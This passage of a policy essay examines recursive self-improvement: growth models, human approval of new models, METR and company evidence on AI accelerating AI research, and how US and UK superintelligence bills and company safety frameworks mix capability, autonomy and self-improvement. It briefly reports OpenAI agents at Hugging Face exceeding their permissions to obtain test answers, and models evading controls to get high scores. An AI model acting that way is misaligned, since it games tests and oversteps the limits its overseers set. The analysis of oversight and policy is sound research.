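When r is near the boundary, it is extremely hard for a company or regulator to predict an explosion by estimating r. Suppose again that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| r | A after 1 year | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | No finite value |

After the first year, each figure differs from the next by only about 5%. Measures of AI ability are rarely that precise, so the data could fit all three.

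Exact measurements would not settle the question either, because r may change. Progress could speed up for years and then hit a bottleneck, or slow down until someone got past one. Ord shows that whether there is a singularity depends on the whole path of growth, so data from part of the path can neither confirm a singularity nor rule it out. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the older models would suggest a singularity. But if that pattern continued, A would grow about 310-fold in a year and still be finite on every later date. An r above 1 is therefore some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 some evidence against. Ord suggests also looking at how r is changing and how far generation time can fall, and says governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times.

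By the same reasoning, RSI could be dangerous even if Thorstad is right about every growth curve. Suppose that it made research ten times faster and then had no further effect. The growth curve would keep its shape, and nobody would call it an explosion, but developers would make ten years' progress every year. A developer three months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth two and a half years at the old pace. Ord warns that AI safety research, careful decisions inside companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match.

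### What the argument assumes about autonomy

None of the premises requires people to leave the process, and the successor arrangement keeps an engineer in it. But the explosive models leave people out. The step L = C·A includes only AI researchers, and in Eth and Davidson's scenario AI systems replace human researchers throughout the software loop.

Suppose the company has people spend three weeks testing and approving each new model before it can work on its successor. However fast the AI becomes, there can be no more than about 17 generations a year. By Ord's theorem, a singularity through this process is impossible. But if each generation doubled A, A would still rise more than 100,000-fold in a year. If each added 10%, A would rise about fivefold. Human approval can therefore rule out a singularity without making progress slow.

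Approval would also take up a larger share of each cycle as the AI got faster. If the AI needed only one day to build each model, the three weeks of approval would be more than 95% of the cycle, and dropping them would make the cycle 22 times as fast. Gwern's argument about the pressure to take people out of the process is stronger here than in ordinary software work, because saving time in one round also makes every later round start sooner.

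Approving new models would not control every loop, either, because a model might improve its own tools or the software around it many times between approvals. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements fairly quickly if the model itself stays the same, but a company that wanted people to oversee all self-improvement would have to cover these changes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a less obvious assumption about autonomy. It defines human-only tasks as those AI cannot do, so their share falls as capability rises, and it divides the remaining work between people and AI in whatever way produces the most research. A real company could keep a person on a task that AI had learned to do, because it wanted the result checked or because the law required it. The speed of the loop therefore depends on which tasks companies actually hand over to AI, as well as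 on which tasks AI can do.

Chalmers considered building AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. Such AI would seem less risky in responsible hands, but any explosion involving it would also be limited, and Chalmers expected somebody to build more autonomous systems eventually. Still, Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. People, or the AI systems themselves, might choose not to build the next generation or might stop others from doing so. Cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, agreed in a discussion with Chalmers that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

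## The evidence on AI speeding up AI research

The growth models describe what would happen if AI made AI research faster and faster. Since 2025, companies and outside researchers have been measuring how much AI contributes to that research, and some of their figures support much stronger claims than others.

Suppose the software company's model starts writing 90% of the changes to its training code. If the company's models gained 10 points a year on some test before and still do, AI does much of the work but research is no faster. If they now gain 20 points every year, AI may have sped up research once. If they gain 20 points in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third on the same computers, each speed-up may be leading to a larger one. Only this last pattern bears directly on an intelligence explosion, but most published figures concern AI's share of the work or the speed of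 research.

### How much of the work AI does

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase that May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they did not shorten the development of the next model by that much.

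Anthropic also tests whether Claude can run experiments. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world gain in training speed. Goldstein nevertheless wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Claude could "run its operating code fifty-two times faster".

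Agents have done much less well where people had already made the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to improve on a version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. Newer models may do better, but a frontier company's training code is probably more like the speedrun's, which experts have already optimized, than like the code in Anthropic's test.

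Research also takes judgement about what to try. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

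In another test, Anthropic picked out 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can apparently catch many of a researcher's mistakes, which is easier than replacing the researcher's judgement.

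Google DeepMind's figures measure AI's share of the work separately from its autonomy. AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Over the same months, the share that engineers handed over entirely to an agent rose only from 7.5% to 11.9%, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The other 88% or so still needed a person's guidance or corrections, and people checked every change before release. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. The laboratory is therefore well into something like the approval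 arrangement but has moved only slightly towards the overnight one.

### Whether research is getting faster

AI can do most of the coding without making better models arrive sooner. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company tracks progress with an index of 92 tests. According to iXBT, the index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI. A real speed-up of 30% could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a few months of data, so the finding is better evidence against a large speed-up at Google than against a small one.

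In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he meant AI helps researchers design and debug its successors, and that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. His remark need not contradict the October report, because AI can be a major factor in progress that would otherwise have slowed, and Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

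Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about 4 times as much. By October, staff in informal polls gave figures as high as 12 times for the newest internal model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered those polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

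Controlled trials would be more reliable, but they have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, a result that is now mainly of historical interest. METR began another trial with newer tools that August. METR (2026) considers the new trial's data unreliable because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial's estimate that AI made work 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, cited by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is probably too low.

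Other estimates fall in between. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.4 times as fast with AI at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times within months. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies that its researchers' output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

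Even a correct figure for one person's tasks would not apply to the whole company. If AI made 55% of the work of building a model 12 times as fast but did not speed up the rest, the whole job would take about half as long. Anthropic has already run into this limit because its engineers' reviews of new code have become a bottleneck.

Critics of *When AI builds itself* doubted that more code meant anything dramatic. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa calls the technology helpful rather than "a great leap". The article also quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train", and notes that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing days earlier. Anthropic therefore had a motive to exaggerate its figures, though that does not make them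 wrong.

METR's investigation of Anthropic partly addresses that concern. From August to October 2026, METR's researchers interviewed staff and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

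Taking all the evidence together, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI.

This is the strongest evidence so far that AI has made research faster, but METR acknowledges its weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team.

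Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

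Progress in pre-training has accelerated at OpenAI. The company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word or part of a word in text it has not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, with the decline accelerating steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

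These figures cover only pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly through post-training and learning to reason step by step. The recent fall therefore looks steep partly because the earlier one was so slow. OpenAI measures the loss on a small set of its own code, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

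### Whether computing power limits the cycle

Even if AI did all the research, it might still have to wait for computers to run its experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu used data on leading AI companies to estimate how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. If computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company will shift towards it if it can swap one for the other, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions.

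Whitfill and Wu obtained opposite answers from two specifications. When they counted all the computing power available for research, computing power and labour came out as substitutes, so a growing number of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same computers. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which means each full-size experiment needs more computing power, the two came out as complements, so a shortage of computing power would soon hold up extra researchers. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large an experiment has to be for researchers to learn anything about a frontier model from it.

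In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, what worked on small models did not transfer cleanly to large ones, which is a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let the same computers run more experiments, but this too would ease the bottleneck without removing it. In the earlier example with an elasticity of one half, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. If the same computers could run twice as many experiments, that limit would rise to four times the original effort. It would rise further only if the computing needed per experiment kept falling.

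METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in that conclusion, Infobae reports. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but continued growth at the old rate may still have been necessary. In an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, compute would not grow at all.

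### Whether each gain feeds a larger one

A doubling in the pace of AI research could be the start of an intelligence explosion, or it could just mean that researchers have better tools. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* collects three successive estimates of the pace at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, relative to the old pace: at least 1.5 times, 1.7 times and 1.9 times. The rise across these estimates is weak evidence that the speedup was growing. METR's 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 before it because METR included newer, unreleased models, and the confidence interval around 1.9 includes both earlier figures. METR also found that AI's contribution to the acceleration grew over time, which is a stronger hint of feedback.

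No published study has shown that the cycle sustains itself. To show this, researchers would need to follow it through several generations and find that models built with AI's help speed up research more than their predecessors did, even as the remaining ideas get harder to find. They would also need to show that extra computing power does not explain the difference.

Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the research firm Gladstone AI that they expected it in 3 to 12 months, iXBT reports. Anthropic does not consider full RSI inevitable. It thinks the most likely outcome is that people keep setting directions while AI does most of the rest and the gains in efficiency compound. It considers it possible but unlikely that progress will stall for lack of chips, energy or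 good research judgement. Some recent forecasts were too low. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Policymakers can safely assume that AI already does a large part of the work at several frontier companies. Whether this has made research much faster is disputed. The pace at Anthropic had probably doubled by October 2026, but no significant change was found at Google. There is also no settled evidence on whether the cycle of AI speeding up AI research can sustain itself. Full automation would be a poor trigger for new safeguards, because AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility, and people were still directing the work at Anthropic when its pace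 had probably doubled.

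## How policy debate runs the three together

In November 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, posted "Ban RSI" online, referring to recursive self-improvement. A day earlier, METR had published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). It bans kinds of AI system rather than a process of improvement, so whether it would stop recursive self-improvement depends on how it defines those systems.

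### The American superintelligence bill

The sponsors raised their standard for superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, proposed to ban any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, when they introduced the bill, their press release described a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Both versions also ban any system capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

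The bill also forbids "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and it pauses the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 training operations, a figure the EU also uses.

| Provision | Trigger | What the trigger picks out |
|---|---|---|
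| Permanent ban | Better than humans across most domains | Capability and generality |
| Permanent ban | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Capability, whoever directs it |
| Ban on precursors | Able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Capability at one kind of work, as a sign of RSI |
| Pause | More than 10^25 training operations | Computing power, as a stand-in for capability |

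None of these triggers depends on how much a company lets its system do alone. Yet Sanders and Casar present the bill as a way to stop companies building machines that humans cannot control. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents went beyond what the company had allowed. The sponsors therefore propose to limit capability, although their main example is a failure to limit autonomy.

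The press release mixes the two when it lists subverting shutdown commands and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" among the "dangerous capabilities" that the new department would remove. Breaking into a computer takes the same skill with or without the owner's permission. If the department removed the skill, security firms could no longer use the model to test their clients' defences. If it trained the model to attack only with permission, the model would keep the skill, and the department would have to check whether the model respected the limit.

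### Whether the ban covers models on sale

Neither description of the bill specifies which humans to compare a system with, or how to count domains. Suppose an agency divides intellectual work into 20 domains and tests a model in each. The model does better than an average adult in 15, better than a typical professional in 9 and better than the best person in the world in 3.

| Compared with | Domains in which the model is better | Wording of 3 September | Wording of 23 September |
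|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 15 of 20 | Banned | Banned |
| A typical professional | 9 of 20 | Probably banned | Allowed |
| The best person in the world | 3 of 20 | Probably allowed | Allowed |

Models now on sale probably meet even the later standard if the comparison is with an average adult. Few adults can write working software, translate between several languages and explain a tax rule, but one general-purpose model can do all three. They fall short if the comparison is with the best person in each field, as their weak results on METR's judgment tasks suggest.

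The rest of the bill supports reading the comparison as a demanding one. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the new rules were in place. Officials would have little to approve if the permanent ban already covered most advanced systems. But a company deciding whether to train a model would have to rely on that inference, and some violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

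The opinion article *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (Townhall, 2026) objected that the announced definition could cover the software in ordinary computers and smartphones. The phrase "or tasks" gave this objection some force, since a phone multiplies, sorts and remembers better than any person. The objection is much weaker against the later phrase "most domains", because a phone's own software does not outperform people at law, medicine or teaching.

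The ban on systems that could disempower humanity does not require a comparison with human performance or autonomy. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", and a dictator who approved every step of an attack would be wielding the system in this sense. But under the September summary, the system had to be able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment. A model without tools might plan a coup but could not carry one out, so whether the ban applied to a model could depend on the software and permissions around it.

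### Research automation as a forbidden trait

The precursor rule affects current practice the most. According to Reason, the bill lists six traits and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The ban covers internal deployment as well as public release. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

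Casar has described the target more narrowly. In the press release, the target is AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told journalists the bill targets RSI, which the article explains as models building better versions of themselves without human input. But AI can greatly accelerate research while people still direct it, so the listed trait covers much more than either description.

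A law that forbade only improvement without human input would allow the software company's successor arrangement, because an engineer accepts or rejects every change to the training code. The listed trait depends instead on the model's capacity. If the model could greatly accelerate AI research, the company would break the law by keeping it, even in the advice arrangement, where the model only explains faults in the invoicing program.

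Reason argues that the rule would outlaw the leading companies' current models. It relies partly on the sponsors' statement that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It accepts that people could debate whether the doubling of pace at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no qualifier.

The quoted wording does not limit the trait to full automation, but a court could still read "automate" as meaning the whole process. No company has automated all of it, and at Google DeepMind engineers handed only about 12% of code changes entirely to agents. Even so, a cautious developer would have to assume its best models had the trait, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

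### The British bill

The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it has the capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible for a function. The definition, which the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026) quotes, does not mention intelligence.

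This test is about power over institutions. A program that could do nothing but shut down every police and hospital network might meet it, while a system that outperformed every scientist but could not obstruct the authorities would not. The definition also does not depend on who gives the orders, so such a program would still have the capability if a foreign intelligence service directed it at every step.

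The definition fits the bill's stated concern with national security, and it avoids an argument over how to compare machines with people. However, a reader who knew only the title would expect a different law. The government would also have to predict whether a system could overcome the authorities, which depends on how well the authorities defend themselves. If hospitals improved their security, a program might no longer count as a "superintelligence" even though the program hadn't changed.

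The American and British bills also use "precursor" differently. In the American bill, it means a trait of an AI system, such as skill at AI research. In the British bill, it means a resource or input that someone could use to develop superintelligence. Officials would monitor and restrict these resources and inputs. Computing power could therefore be a precursor under the British bill but not under the American one.

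When introducing the bill, Sobel said that "this is the least powerful or autonomous that AI systems will ever be". The prediction about power is reasonable, because developers are unlikely to forget how to build today's models. The prediction about autonomy is weaker, because companies can reduce what they permit their systems to do, and a law can require them to do so.

Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres as a last resort, if a problem with them threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure. The power would not depend on a definition of superintelligence, so a simple program could trigger it by causing enough danger. The government rejected the idea, saying that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that people elsewhere could still develop or misuse such systems.

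### The leaders' statement

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* demands that AI remain under human direction, which is a question of autonomy, but proposes to measure capability. The President of the Republic of Finland published the text on 21 September 2026, and its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It also repeats warnings that AI may develop faster than people can manage its risks, which is a concern about pace. Yet the international institution it suggests would convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds".

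A capability threshold can miss a loss of human direction. Knight Capital's router would not have crossed any plausible threshold, yet for 45 minutes nobody at the firm could stop it. A model that people direct completely can also cross the threshold. If the software company's model did so while only advising engineers, states would convene even though the engineers still made every decision.

The mismatch does less harm here than it would in a criminal statute, because crossing the threshold would start a discussion rather than forbid anything, and an occasional unnecessary meeting would matter little. More capable models may also be better at getting around controls, as OpenAI's were in July. The signatories also ask governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, which could reveal systems that exceeded their permission at any level of capability. If these reports could prompt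 a meeting of states as well, the institution would have a trigger that matched the demand for human direction.

### How companies have sorted the risks

Companies that write their own safety frameworks have moved towards separating the three notions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes when the company will add safeguards. Its first version, published in December 2023, had a category called "model autonomy". A model could reach the category's highest level either by surviving and copying itself online with very little human instruction or by carrying out AI research entirely on its own. These are different dangers, and a model could pose one without the other.

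In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that category with "AI self-improvement". It put long-range autonomy and self-replication on a separate list of risks it would study but did not yet track in the same way.

| Company | Earlier category | Later category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model autonomy (2023) | AI self-improvement (2025), with long-range autonomy and self-replication listed apart |
| Anthropic | Self-replication and adaptation (2023) | AI research and development (2024), with autonomy as a checkpoint for further testing |
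| Google DeepMind | Autonomy and machine-learning research, listed apart (2024) | Machine-learning research, plus a category for models that might undermine human control (2025) |

The later categories still differ in what they measure. One of Anthropic's 2024 thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher, and a higher one was the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for accelerating research and another for automating it. A company could reach the acceleration level while its engineers approved every change. It would need a more independent system to reach the automation level, but progress might not speed up if that system only did people's work at the same pace.

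OpenAI's 2025 framework accepted either of two kinds of evidence for its highest level: a research agent better than any human scientist, or a model that made progress possible at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Accepting either is sensible because the company does not have to decide in advance whether full automation or rapid progress will come first.

The older categories partly covered models that exceed their permissions, and separating the categories leaves a gap there. In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke rules to get test answers, not to improve themselves, so a threshold for self-improvement would not have covered their behaviour. A framework that drops autonomy as a category therefore needs another rule for such models.

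### Why the notions run together

One reason is that people use "superintelligence" to mean several things. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also promised to encourage superintelligence. Common Dreams concluded from the remarks that Trump did not know the term had a specialised meaning. Under the new usage, his promise would cover spam filters and satellite navigation as well as anything the bill would ban.

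Some journalists include self-improvement in their definition of superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes it as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains. That definition excludes a system that outperformed everyone but had stopped improving, although the American bill would still cover it because it doesn't require improvement.

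Even the general term "AI" can include autonomy. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, lists several ways for a system to count as artificial intelligence. One is to perform tasks in unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", and another is to learn from experience. A regulator could therefore call one system AI because of how little people supervise it, and another because of how it learns.

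Speakers also present one of these ideas as leading to another. Sanders asked whether people want a superintelligence that, "when it becomes smarter than human beings could act independently of human control". *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, goes further, moving from spending on more powerful AI to the possibility of a self-aware "creature" with its own ambitions. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that future models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human abilities and escape human control.

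These stories contain several claims, and each could be true or false regardless of the others. OpenAI's incident supports the claim that capable systems can exceed the autonomy people allow them. METR's work at Anthropic supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. But researchers have not shown that the cycle can sustain itself, and neither case required a model to be self-aware. A model can evade a control just because the control keeps it from getting a high score. Sanders's "could" is therefore easier to defend than a claim that greater intelligence alone will bring independence.

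Lawmakers have a practical reason to base a law on a single trigger. People who face prison need to know beforehand what the law forbids. An agency can test a model or add up its training compute, but customers may run the same model in thousands of arrangements and change their settings in an afternoon. A threshold for the model is therefore much easier to enforce than a limit on what each customer permits the model to do. Lawmakers can reasonably accept a rough proxy, provided they check whether it still covers the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

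Slogans run the questions together even more. After the midterm elections, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for federal regulation, a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes objects to treating these as one proposal, because the pause would be temporary while only a new act of Congress could undo the ban. Landes also warns against reading local votes on data centres as support for a pause or a ban, since many voters were worried about electricity bills and noise. About 33 of roughly 45 local measures passed, but none dealt with how much autonomy an AI system should have.

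Some critics suspect that commercial interests encourage people to conflate the three notions. Townhall alleges that AI executives use talk of existential danger as marketing, on the reasoning that a product powerful enough to end civilisation must also be powerful enough to transform a customer's business. It names Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang among those who hold similar views.

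That allegation is about motives, and a warning that helps sales can still be correct. It also does not fit everyone who supports the bill. Fortune reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill would ban their employers' most ambitious work, so marketing is an unlikely motive for their support.

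Townhall makes a similar mistake by treating autonomy as if it required desires and consciousness. It argues that today's AI systems are not "autonomous agents with desires, self-preservation instincts, or human-like consciousness", and that such technology is decades away. But an agent can work through a long task without supervision whether or not it desires anything. Companies already sell agents that do this, so doubts about machine consciousness are no reason to delay rules about autonomy.

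### The case that superintelligence talk misleads policy

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a more careful criticism in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. O'Shaughnessy observed that many people took AI's growing autonomy as a step towards superintelligence, but in the most striking examples people still did much of the important work. Scientists had produced supposedly autonomous discoveries by turning old problems into a form that AI could handle.

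O'Shaughnessy proposed that policymakers ask whether fear of superintelligence was diverting resources from existing problems, justifying costly measures or excluding people from the debate. The White House's 2023 voluntary agreement with AI companies illustrated the first danger. Its commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so the companies took on few duties for the products they were already selling. O'Shaughnessy said this focus on future models mirrored lobbying by companies such as OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licences for future models while avoiding questions in Congress about privacy and copyright.

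O'Shaughnessy used licences for training advanced models to illustrate the danger of costly measures, expecting them to burden small companies and open-source developers and make it harder for them to compete with large companies. A focus on national security could also move decisions into forums such as the G7, where civil-rights groups and poorer countries have less influence.

Progress since 2023 has made part of this argument outdated. O'Shaughnessy doubted that more data and computing power would keep producing large gains and stressed that models struggled with simple prompts and unfamiliar events. Models have since improved enormously, and AI now does much of the work at some frontier companies. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems also departed from their instructions, which makes it harder to argue that humans ultimately orchestrate everything AI does.

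The point about triggers has held up better. A rule that covers only models above the current frontier will not cover an ordinary agent that a company has put in charge of benefit payments, however little anyone supervises it. This gap remains even if superintelligence is close, so a government may need one rule for the frontier and another for the benefits agent. People who agree with the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, also have reason to want the second rule.

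### Aguirre's case for joining the three

A law can combine different properties without confusing them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The last two correspond to generality and capability in other frameworks. Aguirre argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine that did the same could replace them outright.

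Systems with only one of the properties are easier to control. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives examples:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| A small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

The chapter uses "Tool AI" for controllable systems, including very powerful ones, but does not call them safe. A chainsaw is a tool that can kill someone, while a pet tiger poses a different problem because it acts on its own. Systems with two of the properties carry more risk than those with one and would need considerable work to manage.

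Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high levels of all three, meaning that a victim would not have to prove the developer was careless. A developer could qualify for protection from this liability by building a weaker, narrower or less autonomous system. This gives a company a reason to keep its engineer in the approval arrangement. The American precursor rule gives no such reason, because a model with a forbidden trait stays illegal however closely people supervise it.

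A rule can cover far fewer systems if it joins its conditions with "and" rather than "or". Suppose a regulator examines 100 systems and finds that 40 are highly capable, 30 are highly autonomous and 10 can greatly accelerate AI research. Five systems have all three properties and none has exactly two. A rule that required all three would cover 5 systems, while a rule that required at least one would cover 70.

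The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill from 2025, describes a combination of this kind. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's testing programme would look at systems that run for long periods without people, think at least as well as humans in most fields and might rewrite themselves to escape control. According to the text on congress.wiki, the programme would also help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or exceed human oversight. Listing the properties together makes sense here because the purpose is to find out how they are connected, and the testers could report that a system had one property but not another.

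A rule based on the combination would not be enough by itself, because some systems are dangerous without all three properties. A program that accurately predicts toxicity could help a poisoner even if it has almost no autonomy. *Engineering the future* accepts that Tool AI could give a malicious person the equivalent of a loyal team of chemists, and suggests strict limits on which powerful systems companies release to the public. Aguirre also proposes caps on the computing power developers use to train and run AI, so the liability rule would be one measure among several.

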